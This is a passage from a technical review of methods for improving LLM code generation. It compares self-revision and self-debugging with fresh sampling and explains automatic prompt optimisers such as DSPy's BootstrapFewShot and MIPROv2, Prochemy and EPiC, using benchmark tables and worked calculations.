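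Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in one of the Self-Refine experiments, in which the model has to write a sentence using up to 30 given concepts. The feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. With Self-Refine's own prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 in seven calls. With a clearer first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and adding revision lowered the score to 75.1. The same mistake is easy to make with code. If the review prompt contains a checklist about empty inputs and return types, that checklist belongs in the first prompt, where using it takes only one call.

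Rereading does less damage to code. Chen and colleagues ran Self-Debug without executing any code, and in most settings the score stayed level or rose by up to five points. The exception was Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, whose score on MBPP fell from 61.4% to 57.6% when it judged its programs without explaining them first. GPT-3.5's score for translating C++ functions into Python did not change, which they attribute to overconfidence. A model that is sure of its first answer rarely changes it, which limits both the harm and the benefit.

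### Tests that the model writes for itself

When a model runs its code on tests it wrote itself, the interpreter computes the output, so the model can't get that step wrong. But the model still supplies the expected results, and errors in them can lead it to revise the code incorrectly.

These errors are common, at least for small models. Qwen3-4B, which solved about 76% of tasks with a standard prompt in Yoon and colleagues' experiments, wrote an error-free set of tests for only 63% of HumanEval problems. If mistakes in the tests and in the code were unrelated, the program would be right and at least one of its tests wrong for 0.76 × 0.37, or about 28%, of tasks. The program would be wrong for another 24%. So even if the tests caught every wrong program, more than half of the programs that failed a test would be correct.

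Mistakes in tests and code are surely correlated in practice, since a hard problem makes both more likely. This correlation reduces false alarms, but it also produces more cases like the touching intervals, where the code and the test share a misunderstanding and the draft passes. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that Reflexion depends on the model's ability to evaluate itself and offers no guarantee of success.

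A false alarm does no harm if the model recognises that the test is wrong, so a developer can have the model check each failing test against the description before editing the program. For `merge`, this would work for a test that expects `[[1, 3]]` from `[1, 10]` and `[2, 3]`, since the description clearly rules out that result. It would not help with touching intervals, because the description doesn't specify how to handle them.

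The model can also look at what happens inside the program while it runs, such as the values of variables, and not only at whether the final output matches the test. Pujar and colleagues describe a 2025 study, which they call *Revisiting Self-Debugging*, that tried both approaches with tests the model wrote itself. A record of variable values is reliable even when the expected output is wrong. Seeing `merged` change from `[[1, 10]]` to `[[1, 3]]` would alert a programmer to the bug without any test.

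### What running the code adds to trusted tests

Chen and colleagues' two experiments with Python code show how much execution matters, because they ran Self-Debug with and without it on the same models. The first was the translation task, with 560 C++ functions and ten tests for each. The second was MBPP, with 500 tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. In the last two columns, the model also explained its code:

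| Task | Model | First program | Revised without running | Revised with test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ to Python | Codex | 80.4 | 83.9 | 92.5 |
| C++ to Python | GPT-3.5 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 92.7 |
| C++ to Python | GPT-4 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 90.4 |
| MBPP | Codex | 61.4 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
| MBPP | GPT-3.5 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 74.2 |
| MBPP | GPT-4 | 72.8 | 76.0 | 80.4 |

In the translation task, GPT-4's initial prompt included all ten tests, with their inputs and expected outputs. Reviewing the code without executing it raised GPT-4's score by less than a point, while running the same tests raised it by 13 points. A perfect reader could have worked out the test results from the code, so the gain came entirely from an interpreter accurately doing computation that the model does unreliably.

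Most of the benefit can come from telling the model only whether its program passed. When Codex was told that its translation was wrong, without the failing case or an explanation, its score rose from 80.4% to 89.3%, about three quarters of the gain from full feedback. The pass or fail signal means that correct programs are left alone, so revision breaks none of them, and the model gets another try at the rest.

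The scores in the last column are not comparable with ordinary pass@1, because the same tests guided and scored the translation repairs. For MBPP, the model saw one of the three scoring tests, and that test probably supplied some of the missing specification. Chen and colleagues report that reordering the function's arguments and matching their types could fix more than 10% of the first programs on MBPP. A description in English often omits the order and types of the arguments.

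### Revise the draft or start again?

A revision takes at least one more call to the model. That call usually uses many tokens, since the model has to read the old code and the error and write its criticism. The same tokens could be used to generate a new program from the original prompt. If trusted tests are available to choose the better program, the fair baseline for a draft and one revision is two drafts, but most papers compare with a single draft.

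How hard that baseline is to beat depends on where the failures are. Suppose a model solves half of a benchmark's tasks 80% of the time and never solves the other half. One try solves

$$0.5 \times 0.8 = 40\%$$

of the tasks, and two independent tries solve

$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.2^2) = 48\%.$$

A second fresh draft turns 8 of the 60 percentage points of failure into successes, or about 13%, so a repair prompt has to fix a larger share of the failed programs to do better. Fifty of those 60 points are tasks that the model never solves from the original prompt, and repair has its best chance of beating a fresh draft on these tasks.

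Now suppose the model has a 40% chance of solving each task on any independent try. One try still solves 40% of tasks on average, but two solve 64%, so a repair has to fix more than 40% of failures to beat a second try. The repair rate needed to beat a second try can therefore differ greatly between two benchmarks with the same pass@1, and a repair rate reported alone doesn't show whether repairing was worthwhile.

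The more tokens a revision uses, the more failures it has to fix. If a revision in the first example uses as many tokens as two fresh drafts, the first draft and its revision together have to beat three drafts, which solve 49.6% of tasks, so the revision would need to fix 16% of the failures. But this share drops quickly once a few drafts have failed. After two drafts, 52% of tasks remain unsolved and a third draft adds only 1.6 points, so a revision has to fix just over 3% of the remaining failures. This suggests drafting several programs first and revising only if they all fail.

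#### Repair trees

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repairing failed programs with writing new ones, using Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The tasks came from HumanEval and from 300 problems in APPS, a set of coding interview and competition problems. For each task, a model wrote some drafts, and the researchers ran them on the full set of tests. If none passed, the model wrote one or more explanations of what was wrong with each draft, each followed by a repair. The researchers then compared the chance that at least one program passed with the chance when the model wrote the same total number of programs from scratch.

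On APPS, GPT-4 did better when it spread its budget over many drafts:

- Ten drafts with one repair each, 20 programs in all, solved 1.05 times as many tasks as 20 fresh drafts.
- Two drafts with ten repairs each, 22 programs in all, solved 0.97 times as many as 22 fresh drafts.

Its largest gain over fresh drafts in any setting was 8%. GPT-3.5 gained slightly on APPS, and only with the largest numbers of drafts. On the competition problems alone, though, its gain reached 34%. On HumanEval, Code Llama gained up to 10% and GPT-3.5 up to 3%. These gains are relative, so an 8% gain on a 50% pass rate would be four percentage points. Counting tokens instead of programs gave the same overall trends.

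The worked example helps explain why the gains are so modest. Olausson and colleagues found that models repair programs more often on easy tasks, but those are the tasks that another draft would solve anyway. Writing several drafts also makes it more likely that one is close to correct, while ten repairs of the same bad draft tend to keep its approach.

The results carry some risk of statistical artefacts because those for different settings are not independent. To save computation, the researchers generated one large tree of programs per task and sampled from it at random to get the results for all the smaller settings.

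They suspected that the weak link was the explanation of the error, and tested this in two ways. In the first, a stronger model explained the errors of a weaker one. Code Llama with explanations from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 with explanations from GPT-4, beat both fresh drafts and their own self-repair at every budget. In the second, 16 programmers wrote explanations for 40 failed GPT-4 programs, two for each. GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs from every explanation, its own and theirs. The table shows the percentage of repairs that passed:

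| Explanation by | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.6 | 19.3 | 3.7 | 33.3 |
| A programmer | 62.2 | 45.7 | 14.7 | 52.6 |

The programmers' advantage grew from about 1.5 times on the introductory problems to four times on the competition problems. Only 2 of their 80 explanations included Python or pseudocode that GPT-4 could have copied. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, and the programmers' in 7. The programmers' explanations sometimes expressed uncertainty, but GPT-4's never did.

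As with plans, help from outside was worth much more than what the model produced for itself.

#### Three tries at a competition problem

*What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison on harder problems. Its main benchmark, CodeContests, has 165 test problems from programming competitions. Each problem has public tests, which the model can use while it works, and private tests for the final score. Withholding the private tests is closer to real use than showing the model all the scoring tests.

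Their measure, pass n@k, allows k programs and n submissions, with the public tests deciding which programs to submit. Pass 1@3 therefore gives every method three programs and one submission. The percentages are for a temperature of 0.2:

| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 17.0 | 23.2 | 27.8 |
| Three fresh programs | 27.6 | 27.3 | 32.9 |
| Three fresh programs with chain-of-thought | 29.0 | 28.9 | 31.8 |
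| One program and up to two revisions | 23.1 | 29.5 | 35.4 |
| The same with chain-of-thought | 31.5 | 31.5 | 40.1 |

Revision seems to help all three models compared with writing a single program. It scores two or three points higher than writing three fresh programs for the Llama models, but 4.5 points lower, or about seven problems, for GPT-4o.

The low temperature also puts fresh programs at a disadvantage because it makes them similar. At a temperature of 1, Llama 3.1 70B solved 24.1% of problems both with three fresh programs and with revision, so revision's small advantage disappeared.

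Revision did best when the model had to reason about the problem as well as the error. The most effective approach for the Llama 3.1 models was to write the first program directly and add a reasoning prompt only after a failure, similar to the method of planning only after a failure. Zheng and colleagues count programs and not tokens, so their comparison leaves out the extra tokens used for reasoning. With 30 programs and ten submissions, chain-of-thought alone raised Llama 3.1 70B from 42.3% to 47.8%, and adding revision raised it to 48.4%, so most of the gain came from the reasoning.

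More detailed feedback didn't reliably help. The researchers tried four levels, from a pass or fail result to a debugger's record of intermediate values. With more detail, successive programs became more alike, because the models patched their existing code instead of looking for another approach. For most models, a pass or fail result or a list of failed tests worked best. In Chen and colleagues' translation task, by contrast, showing GPT-4 the failed tests raised its score from 80.9% to 88.8%. The tasks probably explain the difference. A translated function already has the right algorithm and only needs a local fix, while a failed competition program often needs a new approach.

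A large weakness of fresh samples is that they are hard to choose between without trusted tests. Chen and colleagues found that one Codex draft revised with Self-Debug matched a majority vote over 16 drafts on Spider, a benchmark of database queries with no tests in the task. Voting can beat discussion, though. In Huang and colleagues' maths experiments, a majority vote over nine GPT-3.5 answers scored 88.2%, while a debate between three copies of the model, also using nine answers in total, scored 83.0%.

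### When further rounds stop paying

Most of the benefit comes from the first round of revision. In Self-Refine's code optimisation task, the average score across three models rose from 22.0 for the first draft to 27.0, 27.9 and 28.8 after one, two and three rounds. Chen and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds, but most successful repairs took no more than three. On database queries, rounds after the first changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

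Zheng and colleagues show that revision can look more effective than it is when the measure ignores how many programs the model generates. If ten attempts at a problem can each be revised without limit, the pass rate keeps rising with every extra turn. With a fixed budget of 100 programs and ten submissions, a limit of three turns worked best, and longer chains of revision did worse than starting again.

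The pattern changes when the agent gets new evidence in every round. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had agents make existing code faster without changing what it does. After each submission, the system rebuilds the project, runs the affected tests, and measures the program again with a profiler, which records where the program spends its time. The agent gets these measurements and has to continue, for up to five submissions. On GSO, a benchmark of 102 optimisation tasks, the average speedup rose from 2.5 times after the first submission to 6.4 times after the fifth. The number of tasks with a failed build or test fell from 53 to 5.

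These rounds probably kept helping for two reasons. Each improvement moves the bottleneck, so the next profile contains new information. Also, revising for correctness ends when the program passes its tests, but revising for speed has no natural end point. A later version can still be slower, so the system keeps the fastest correct version rather than the last one. In one task, the fourth version ran 5.87 times as fast as the original and the fifth 5.85 times.

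### Newer models

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so the question is whether revision still adds anything. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning on, as part of EvoCodeBench. The agent submitted a solution to LeetCode's online judge. If the judge rejected it, the agent received the error, including the failing test case for wrong answers, and had up to three revisions. These are the results on 100 recent problems:

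| Language | Solved, one attempt | Solved, up to three revisions | Compile errors, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 79 | 87 | 0, 0 | 14, 9 |
| C++ | 84 | 99 | 2, 0 | 10, 1 |
| Java | 84 | 98 | 2, 0 | 9, 1 |
| Go | 82 | 95 | 9, 0 | 7, 5 |
| Kotlin | 75 | 95 | 8, 0 | 10, 4 |

Compile errors are the easiest to fix, and revision removed all of them. The compiler's message usually gives the line and the reason, so the model needs little judgement to correct the code. Fixing these errors accounts for much of the gain in Go and Kotlin.

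The comparison is with one attempt, so part of the gain could come from having four tries. As a rough estimate, if the model had the same chance of solving each failed problem on a fresh try, three fresh tries would need a success rate of about 15% each to match the 8 of 21 Python failures that revision fixed. In C++, where revision fixed 15 of 16 failures, they would need about 60% each. So the feedback itself must have produced much of the gain in C++, and probably in Java, while in Python fresh tries might have done as well. The judge's error messages also revealed parts of the hidden tests, which a developer would not have in real work.

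*PerfAgent* compares revision with fresh attempts, a control that EvoCodeBench lacks. The baseline made five independent attempts at each task, and an oracle that knew the scores picked the best one. The system with profiler feedback beat this baseline and cost less. This result favours revision more clearly than the 2023 and 2024 experiments did, plausibly because the feedback was better. In one NumPy task, Python's built-in profiler, which covers only Python code, did not show that 80% of the time went into allocating memory in C. The system used a profiler that did, and the agent wrote a new C routine.

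With GPT-5.1, the system matched or beat a human expert's speedup on 39.2% of GSO tasks, compared with 19.6% for OpenHands, a widely used coding agent. On a second benchmark, it scored 74% and OpenHands scored 26%. The two systems are built on different agents, so not all of this gap comes from the feedback.

Results for security are more mixed. Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, had models look for vulnerabilities in generated web applications, repair them, and check the result against functional tests and simulated attacks. Repeated repair using test results produced more applications that were both secure and correct than a single repair did. The gain was clearest when the model worked on a single file and least reliable across a whole project. The models' vulnerability reports usually named a location and suggested a fix, but even detailed reports did not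 always lead to a secure and working program. Detailed criticism can be wrong, as GPT-4's explanations of its failed programs often were.

### Execution against chain-of-thought across papers

Few experiments directly compare self-reflection with chain-of-thought prompting. Pujar and colleagues instead compared other researchers' published scores for methods tested on the same model and benchmark. Methods that run the code tended to score higher than methods that only plan. With GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, Self-Debug and µFix, a method that combines reasoning prompts with test feedback, beat self-planning and structured plans. µFix also beat both planning methods on APPS.

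Pujar and colleagues say only that reported results "suggest" this for some benchmarks. They take each number from its original paper and don't adjust for differences in prompts, test software or evaluation details. Those differences can be large. For instance, Chen and colleagues' MBPP prompt includes one of the three tests used to score the program, which makes the task easier than if all three were hidden. Methods that run code also tend to generate several programs per task, while a planning prompt normally generates one, so the comparison partly reflects the extra attempts.

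The same survey compares revision with methods that sample many programs and search among them. These also beat planning methods, but their scores are close to those of revision. CodeTree, which searches a tree of plans and programs, scored 94.5% on HumanEval and 80.7% on MBPP+, compared with 92.1% and 76.5% for *Revisiting Self-Debugging*. On HumanEval+, self-debugging scored higher, with 87.8% to CodeTree's 86.0%, a difference of three tasks out of 164. Pujar and colleagues leave open which approach is better.

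### What a reflection prompt can still change in a coding agent

In 2023, developers had to build the revision loop themselves, but today's coding agents come with it. Dong and colleagues describe agents that normally analyse requirements, write code, run tests, diagnose errors and apply fixes, and they list reflection among an agent's core components, alongside planning, memory and tool use. Telling such an agent to review its work mostly repeats what it already does. Anthropic's advice to remove such instructions for Claude Opus 5 is consistent with this.

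Agents still make mistakes that instructions could address. Deng and colleagues found that agents doing optimisation work skipped profiling or used a poor profiler, stopped after the first change that passed the tests, and ran too few tests to notice what they had broken. Simply asking them to keep going was not enough to prevent early stopping, because they stopped again after a marginal change. They needed a measured target and a fresh check of every version.

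The useful parts of a reflection prompt are therefore the ones that settle which evidence the agent collects and what it does with it. For the intervals task in a real project, the instruction might be:

> After each change, run the tests in `tests/test_intervals.py`. If a test contradicts the description, report it and do not change the code to fit the test. If the code still fails after three revisions, discard it and write a new version from the description. Keep the last version that passed every test.

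The first sentence points the agent to trusted tests, which it might otherwise replace with its own. The limit of three comes from the experiments on repeated repair, and starting again helps keep the agent from endlessly patching a bad approach. How well this exact wording works would need to be tested on the project's own tasks.

Reflection prompts can also cover qualities that the tests don't measure, such as speed and readability. An agent that stops when the tests pass won't go on to replace a slow loop or rename `x`. Self-Refine's largest gains on code were in qualities like these. Here too, specific feedback worked slightly better than a generic request. ChatGPT's score for making programs faster was 27.5 with specific feedback, 26.0 with a generic request for more efficient code, and 24.8 when it revised without feedback.

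## DSPy and the automatic search for instructions and examples

Automatic prompt optimisation runs once on a set of sample tasks and produces a prompt that a developer can reuse for every later task of the same kind. Self-reflection, by contrast, repeats its extra work for each task, starting from the same prompt.

### A search with four parts

An automatic prompt optimiser is a search program. Four choices define it:

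1. The space of prompts, meaning the parts of the prompt that the search may change. These can be the instruction, the few-shot examples or both.
2. The proposer, which produces new candidates. It is usually a language model that rewrites earlier prompts.
3. The metric, the function that scores an output. For code, it typically returns 1 if the program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The selection rule, which determines which candidates the search develops further and which one it returns.

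For a space of prompts 𝒫, a set of sample tasks T and a metric m, the search looks for

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} m\big(t, \text{model}(p, t)\big),$$

where model(p, t) is the program that the model writes for task t with prompt p. No search can try every possible instruction in English, so the methods differ mainly in how they decide what to try next.

An optimised prompt can add information about the tests that a model's own plan can't, because the sample tasks and their tests come from outside the model. The information arrives slowly, though, since each pass or fail result carries at most one bit. One bit would be enough for the touching intervals, where 0.97 bits are missing, but only if the proposer happens to suggest a prompt that mentions shared endpoints.

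A few general-purpose methods established the approach. In APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), a model writes a batch of candidate instructions, and the program scores them and keeps the best. OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting) also shows the model the results of earlier candidates, so it can build on what scored well. Lemos, Alves and Ferraz (2025), in *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, describe both as black-box methods, meaning that the search relies on scores alone. TextGrad uses written criticism instead of a bare score and passes it back through a chain of model calls, much as training passes numerical gradients back through a neural network.

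### The intervals task in DSPy

DSPy is an open-source Python framework that began at Stanford in 2022. A developer describes a task in code, and DSPy writes the prompt and can then optimise it. A short program for tasks like `merge` might look like this:

```python
import dspy

dspy.configure(lm=dspy.LM("openai/gpt-5.4-nano"))

class WriteFunction(dspy.Signature):
    """Write a Python function that fits the description."""
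    task: str = dspy.InputField()
    code: str = dspy.OutputField()

write = dspy.ChainOfThought(WriteFunction)

def all_tests_pass(example, prediction, trace=None):
    return run_tests(prediction.code, example.tests)

merge_task = dspy.Example(
    task="Write a Python function `merge(intervals)` ...",
    tests="assert merge([[1, 3], [3, 5]]) == [[1, 5]]",
).with_inputs("task")

optimizer = dspy.BootstrapFewShot(metric=all_tests_pass)
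better_write = optimizer.compile(write, trainset=[merge_task, ...])
```

The signature defines the inputs and outputs, and its first line of text becomes the instruction in the prompt. The module determines how the model gets from input to output. `ChainOfThought` adds a field for reasoning before the code, while `Predict` has the model write the code directly. Replacing `ChainOfThought` with `Predict` therefore turns a chain-of-thought prompt into a zero-shot one and changes nothing else, so the two are easy to compare.

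The metric calls `run_tests`, which the developer has to write. This function runs the generated code in a sandbox and returns `True` only if every test passes. The call to `with_inputs` marks `task` as the only input, so the model never receives the tests. The optimiser takes the DSPy program, the metric and the sample tasks, and returns a copy of the program with a new prompt. The developer can save that copy as a text file, read it and edit it.

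A metric that returns the share of tests passed can lead DSPy to accept faulty code. According to DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family*, the optimiser converts the metric's result to true or false unless the developer sets a threshold, and Python treats any number other than zero as true. A `merge` function without the `max` could therefore pass two tests out of three, score 0.67 and count as a success.

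### Turning passing programs into examples

BootstrapFewShot, the simplest of DSPy's search methods, leaves the instruction alone and fills the prompt with solved tasks, most of which the model can produce itself:

1. DSPy copies the program to serve as a "teacher" and puts some labelled tasks into its prompt. The developer can choose a stronger model as the teacher.
2. The teacher attempts each sample task at temperature 1. DSPy first removes that task from the teacher's examples, so that it can't copy the answer.
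3. The metric scores the result. If the program passes, DSPy keeps the whole trace: the task, the reasoning and the code.
4. DSPy places up to four of these traces in the new prompt. It then adds labelled tasks from the sample set until the prompt has up to 16 examples.

The labelled tasks in steps 1 and 4 need written solutions. If the sample set has only descriptions and tests, all the useful examples must come from passing traces.

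Suppose `merge` is one of the sample tasks. The model writes `<=` six times out of ten, and only those programs pass the test with touching intervals. If DSPy allows three attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. DSPy then keeps the passing trace as a few-shot example, including the `<=` and the reasoning that led to it. If the developer later uses the new prompt for `free_slots(bookings)`, a function that lists the gaps between bookings, the example shows the project's convention of merging touching intervals. Without it, the model might keep touching bookings separate and return an empty slot `[3, 3]`.

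The filter catches only the mistakes that the tests catch. If a program without the `max` passes them, its mistake goes into every later prompt.

One pass of this process might pick a poor set of examples, so BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch repeats it with the sample tasks in different orders and with different numbers of examples, scores each resulting prompt, and returns the best. By default it generates 16 candidates. Three candidates are fixed: the prompt with no examples, the prompt with labelled examples only, and the result of one pass in the original order. Including the prompt with no examples is a sensible precaution because examples badly damaged Java scores in Cheng and Mastropaolo's experiments.

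The precaution works only if the scores are fair. When the developer supplies no separate validation tasks, DSPy scores the candidates on the training tasks, and some of those have their solutions in the prompt. Li, Chen and colleagues found on LeetCode problems that models do very well when the prompt contains the solution. With 20 sample tasks and four examples, a candidate could solve up to four more tasks than the zero-shot prompt just because its prompt includes their solutions.

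When many prompts have noisy scores, the highest score also tends to overstate the winning prompt's accuracy. If 16 prompts each have a 60% chance of solving any task, the standard error of each score on 50 validation tasks is about 6.9 points. The highest of the 16 scores is, on average, about 1.77 standard errors above the true rate, so the winner would appear to solve about 72% of tasks although it is no better than the others. Correcting this requires scoring the winner on held-out tasks.

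### MIPROv2: instructions and examples together

MIPROv2 searches over instructions and examples at once. DSPy's reference page describes three steps:

1. Bootstrapping. DSPy runs the program on sample tasks and builds several sets of examples from the traces that pass, as BootstrapFewShot does.
2. Proposing. A model writes a batch of candidate instructions. Its prompt contains a summary of the sample tasks, a summary of the DSPy program, some of the passing traces, and a randomly chosen tip such as "be creative" or "be concise".
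3. Searching. DSPy tries pairs, each consisting of one instruction and one set of examples, and looks for the pair that scores highest.

The third step uses Bayesian optimisation, because trying every pair of instruction and example set would take too long. With 10 instructions and 10 sets of examples, scoring all 100 pairs on 200 validation tasks would take 20,000 runs of the program. DSPy instead keeps a statistical model that predicts how well untried pairs will do from the pairs already tried. Each trial tests one promising pair on a random batch of 35 tasks and updates the predictions. After every five trials, DSPy takes the pair with the best average so far and scores it on all 200 validation tasks. Forty trials would take 3,000 runs, with 1,400 for the batches and 1,600 for the eight full evaluations.

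The batches are too small to rank pairs reliably. At a 60% pass rate, a score on 35 tasks has a standard error of 8.3 percentage points. That is accurate enough for deciding what to try next, because the search combines results from many batches, and the full evaluations decide the winner.

A developer can set the number of examples to zero. MIPROv2 still generates traces and shows them to the proposer, but the final prompt contains only the instruction.

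InferRules also turns examples into instructions. It runs BootstrapFewShot once, then a model uses the traces to write up to ten general rules, which DSPy appends to the instruction. It repeats the rule-writing step to get ten versions by default and keeps the one with the best score. From the passing `merge` trace, the model might derive the rule that ranges sharing an endpoint overlap. A person can quickly check such a rule and delete it if it is wrong, which is much harder when the convention is only implicit in an example.

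### What DSPy recommends

The current version of DSPy is 3.5.0, according to its PyPI page. The pepy.tech page for *dspy-ai*, a companion package under DSPy's older name, dates that version to 10 November 2026. MIPROv2 users now have to install the search library Optuna separately, because DSPy no longer installs it by default, according to a copy of the release notes on SourceForge.

DSPy has about a dozen optimisers and doesn't choose among them automatically. The table combines the advice in DSPy's *Optimizers*, a guide from the spring of 2026, with the numbers of sample tasks that DSPy suggests on another page:

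| Situation | Optimiser | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, or only about 10 sample tasks | BootstrapFewShot | Examples |
| 50 sample tasks or more, and the examples vary in quality | BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch | Examples |
| Different tasks need different examples | KNNFewShot | Examples, retrieved for each new task |
| The instructions look wrong but the examples look fine | COPRO or GEPA | Instructions |
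| The failures share a pattern that the developer can name | SIMBA or InferRules | Examples and rules in the instructions |
| Instructions and examples both look weak, and there is money to spend | MIPROv2 (200 tasks or more) or GEPA | Both (MIPROv2) or instructions (GEPA) |

In each of three rounds, COPRO generates ten new instructions and keeps the best. SIMBA finds the worst results in each batch of tasks and adds a rule or an example to fix them. GEPA rewrites instructions using written feedback on what went wrong.

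DSPy also recommends aiming for 300 sample tasks, with 20% for training and 80% for validation, the opposite of the usual practice for neural networks. The split makes sense because a few tasks are enough to generate ideas for prompts, but it takes many tasks to tell good prompts from lucky ones.

DSPy's guide warns that optimising examples tends to overfit, since the examples describe the sample tasks they came from, whereas a rewritten instruction tends to carry over to new tasks. By contrast, Lemos and colleagues report that in the experiments of Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, who developed the MIPRO method, optimising examples often helped more than optimising instructions alone, and optimising both usually worked best. Neither view is based specifically on code generation. The experiments on few-shot prompting support the guide's view for self-contained algorithm problems, but leaving out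 examples would be a mistake for private libraries.

### Prochemy: an optimiser for code

Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Alchemy*, built an optimiser called Prochemy specifically for code. It changes only the instruction that comes before each task, and it scores candidates by running the programs they lead to. The sample set has 20 tasks. Ten come from a benchmark other than the one used for the final score, so that HumanEval prompts train on MBPP tasks and the reverse. A model writes the other ten as variations on existing tasks, and Prochemy keeps a variation only if its code runs and passes its tests. The search then repeats three steps:

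1. Mutation. A model rewrites the current prompt ten times. The request asks it to improve the prompt so as to get "a more helpful and harmless response", and does not mention code.
2. Evaluation. The coding model attempts all 20 tasks with each of the ten variants, and Prochemy runs the tests.
3. Selection. The variant with the highest weighted score becomes the starting point for the next round. If several tie, all of them do.

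The search ends when the best score has stayed the same for three rounds, or after ten rounds.

The weighting is the unusual part. The weight of task j is the number of variants divided by the number of variants that solved it:

$$w_j = \frac{|P|}{N_{\text{solved}}(j)}$$

A variant's score is the sum of the weights of the tasks it solved. With four variants, a task's weight is four divided by the number of variants that solve it, so a task that all four solve has a weight of 1 and a task that only one solves has a weight of 4.

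The weighting can change the winner. Take four variants and four tasks:

| Task | Variants that solve it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1 |
| B | 1, 2 and 3 | 4/3 |
| C | 1, 2 and 3 | 4/3 |
| D | 4 | 4 |

Variants 1 to 3 solve three tasks each and score about 3.7. Variant 4 solves two tasks but scores 5, so Prochemy builds the next round on it. The rationale is that a prompt that solves a hard task contains something worth keeping, but it may have solved the task by luck. With Prochemy's usual ten variants, a task that only one of them solves has a weight of 10, as much as ten tasks that every variant solves.

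Two other details of Prochemy's design look weak. It recomputes the weights in every round, so scores from different rounds aren't comparable, and an unchanged best score doesn't reliably show that progress has stopped. Its formulas also select each round's winner only from that round's new variants, so if all ten rewrites are worse than the prompt they started from, the better prompt is lost. This may be why running all ten rounds gave lower scores than stopping early (90.2% against 92.1% for GPT-4o on HumanEval), though that gap is only three tasks.

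#### Small gains on new code, large gains on translation

These are some of the pass@1 scores, in percent. "Few-shot" and "CoT" are hand-written prompts, and "Prochemy" starts from the zero-shot prompt and optimises it:

| Benchmark | Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | CoT | Prochemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 72.6 | 75.0 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
| HumanEval | GPT-4o | 90.2 | 90.2 | 91.5 | 92.1 |
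| LiveCodeBench | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 10.9 | 6.9 | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o | 22.8 | 21.8 | 20.8 | 23.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | o1-mini | 40.6 | 38.6 | 36.6 | 44.6 |
| Java to Python (CodeNet) | GPT-4o | 63.5 | 70.0 | 63.5 | 79.5 |
| Java to Python (AVATAR) | GPT-4o | 74.5 | 76.2 | 73.2 | 84.1 |
| Python to Java (AVATAR) | GPT-4o | 66.8 | 68.1 | 64.7 | 78.2 |

Ye and colleagues report gains on HumanEval of 5.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1.9% for GPT-4o, but the first figure is relative and the second is in percentage points. In points, the gains are 3.6 and 1.9, or six and three of the 164 tasks. Each model solved just one more task than with the chain-of-thought prompt.

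Prochemy's reported average gain on LiveCodeBench is 14.15% across four models, but the percentage looks large because the starting scores are so low. With 101 tasks per model, Prochemy solved eight more tasks out of 404. GPT-4o gained one task, and the reasoning model o1-mini gained four. APE, a far simpler method, gained three.

GPT-4o's zero-shot score on HumanEval differs between Prochemy's experiments by more than some of the reported gains. It is 90.2% in the main results but 86.0%, seven tasks fewer, in the experiments that remove parts of Prochemy. Whatever the cause, a baseline that varies this much is unreliable for measuring an improvement of three tasks.

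The consistency of Prochemy's gains is better evidence that its prompts help. It raised the zero-shot score in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, across HumanEval, MBPP and their stricter versions. These are not 16 separate confirmations, because HumanEval and HumanEval+ share the same problems, as do MBPP and MBPP+, but a useless method would be unlikely to raise every score. The prompts probably help a little on new code.

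In code translation, the gains are too large to be luck. On CodeNet's 200 tasks, GPT-4o translated 32 more Java programs into Python correctly. The average relative gains were 13.68% from Java to Python and 8.25% from Python to Java, probably because the plain translation prompt left out something the tests required, such as the output format that a single example supplied in the earlier test with o1-mini. Few-shot examples recovered part of the gap here too.

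#### What the winning prompt contains

Ye and colleagues print one of the optimised prompts for code generation. It describes the model as a Python specialist and stresses that the code should pass any tests in the task. It also asks for careful reading of the description, efficient and accurate code, and a detailed explanation of the code. None of this describes a particular task, and it would not help the model choose between `<=` and `<`. The prompt probably works more like a mild chain-of-thought request. GPT-3.5's answers on HumanEval grew from 358 to 483 tokens on average. In one HumanEval problem, where the first digit of a negative number keeps its minus sign, the zero-shot and chain-of-thought programs dropped the sign, but the program from the optimised prompt kept it.

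The search that found this prompt used very noisy scores. At a 75% pass rate, a score on 20 tasks has a standard error of almost 10 points. Without the weighting, GPT-3.5 ended up at 70.7%, below the 72.6% it reached with the starting prompt.

Optimising for HumanEval with GPT-4o reportedly took about 18,000 tokens in total, which seems far too low. Ten variants on 20 tasks make 200 programs per round. GPT-4o averages more than 600 output tokens per program, so one round would take over 120,000 tokens. The reported total may cover only the calls that rewrite the prompts.

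### EPiC: a new search for every task

Taherkhani, Sepidband and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Prompt Engineering for Cost-Effective Code Generation Using Evolutionary Algorithm*, also evolve prompts for code, but their system, EPiC, runs a separate search for each task. It works as follows:

1. The model writes tests from the task description, and then a program. If the program passes the tests, EPiC returns it.
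2. If it fails, the model writes five longer versions of the description, with input and output types, more explanation and three additional test cases.
3. The model writes a program from each version. The score is the share of the tests from step 1 that the program passes. If one passes them all, EPiC returns it.
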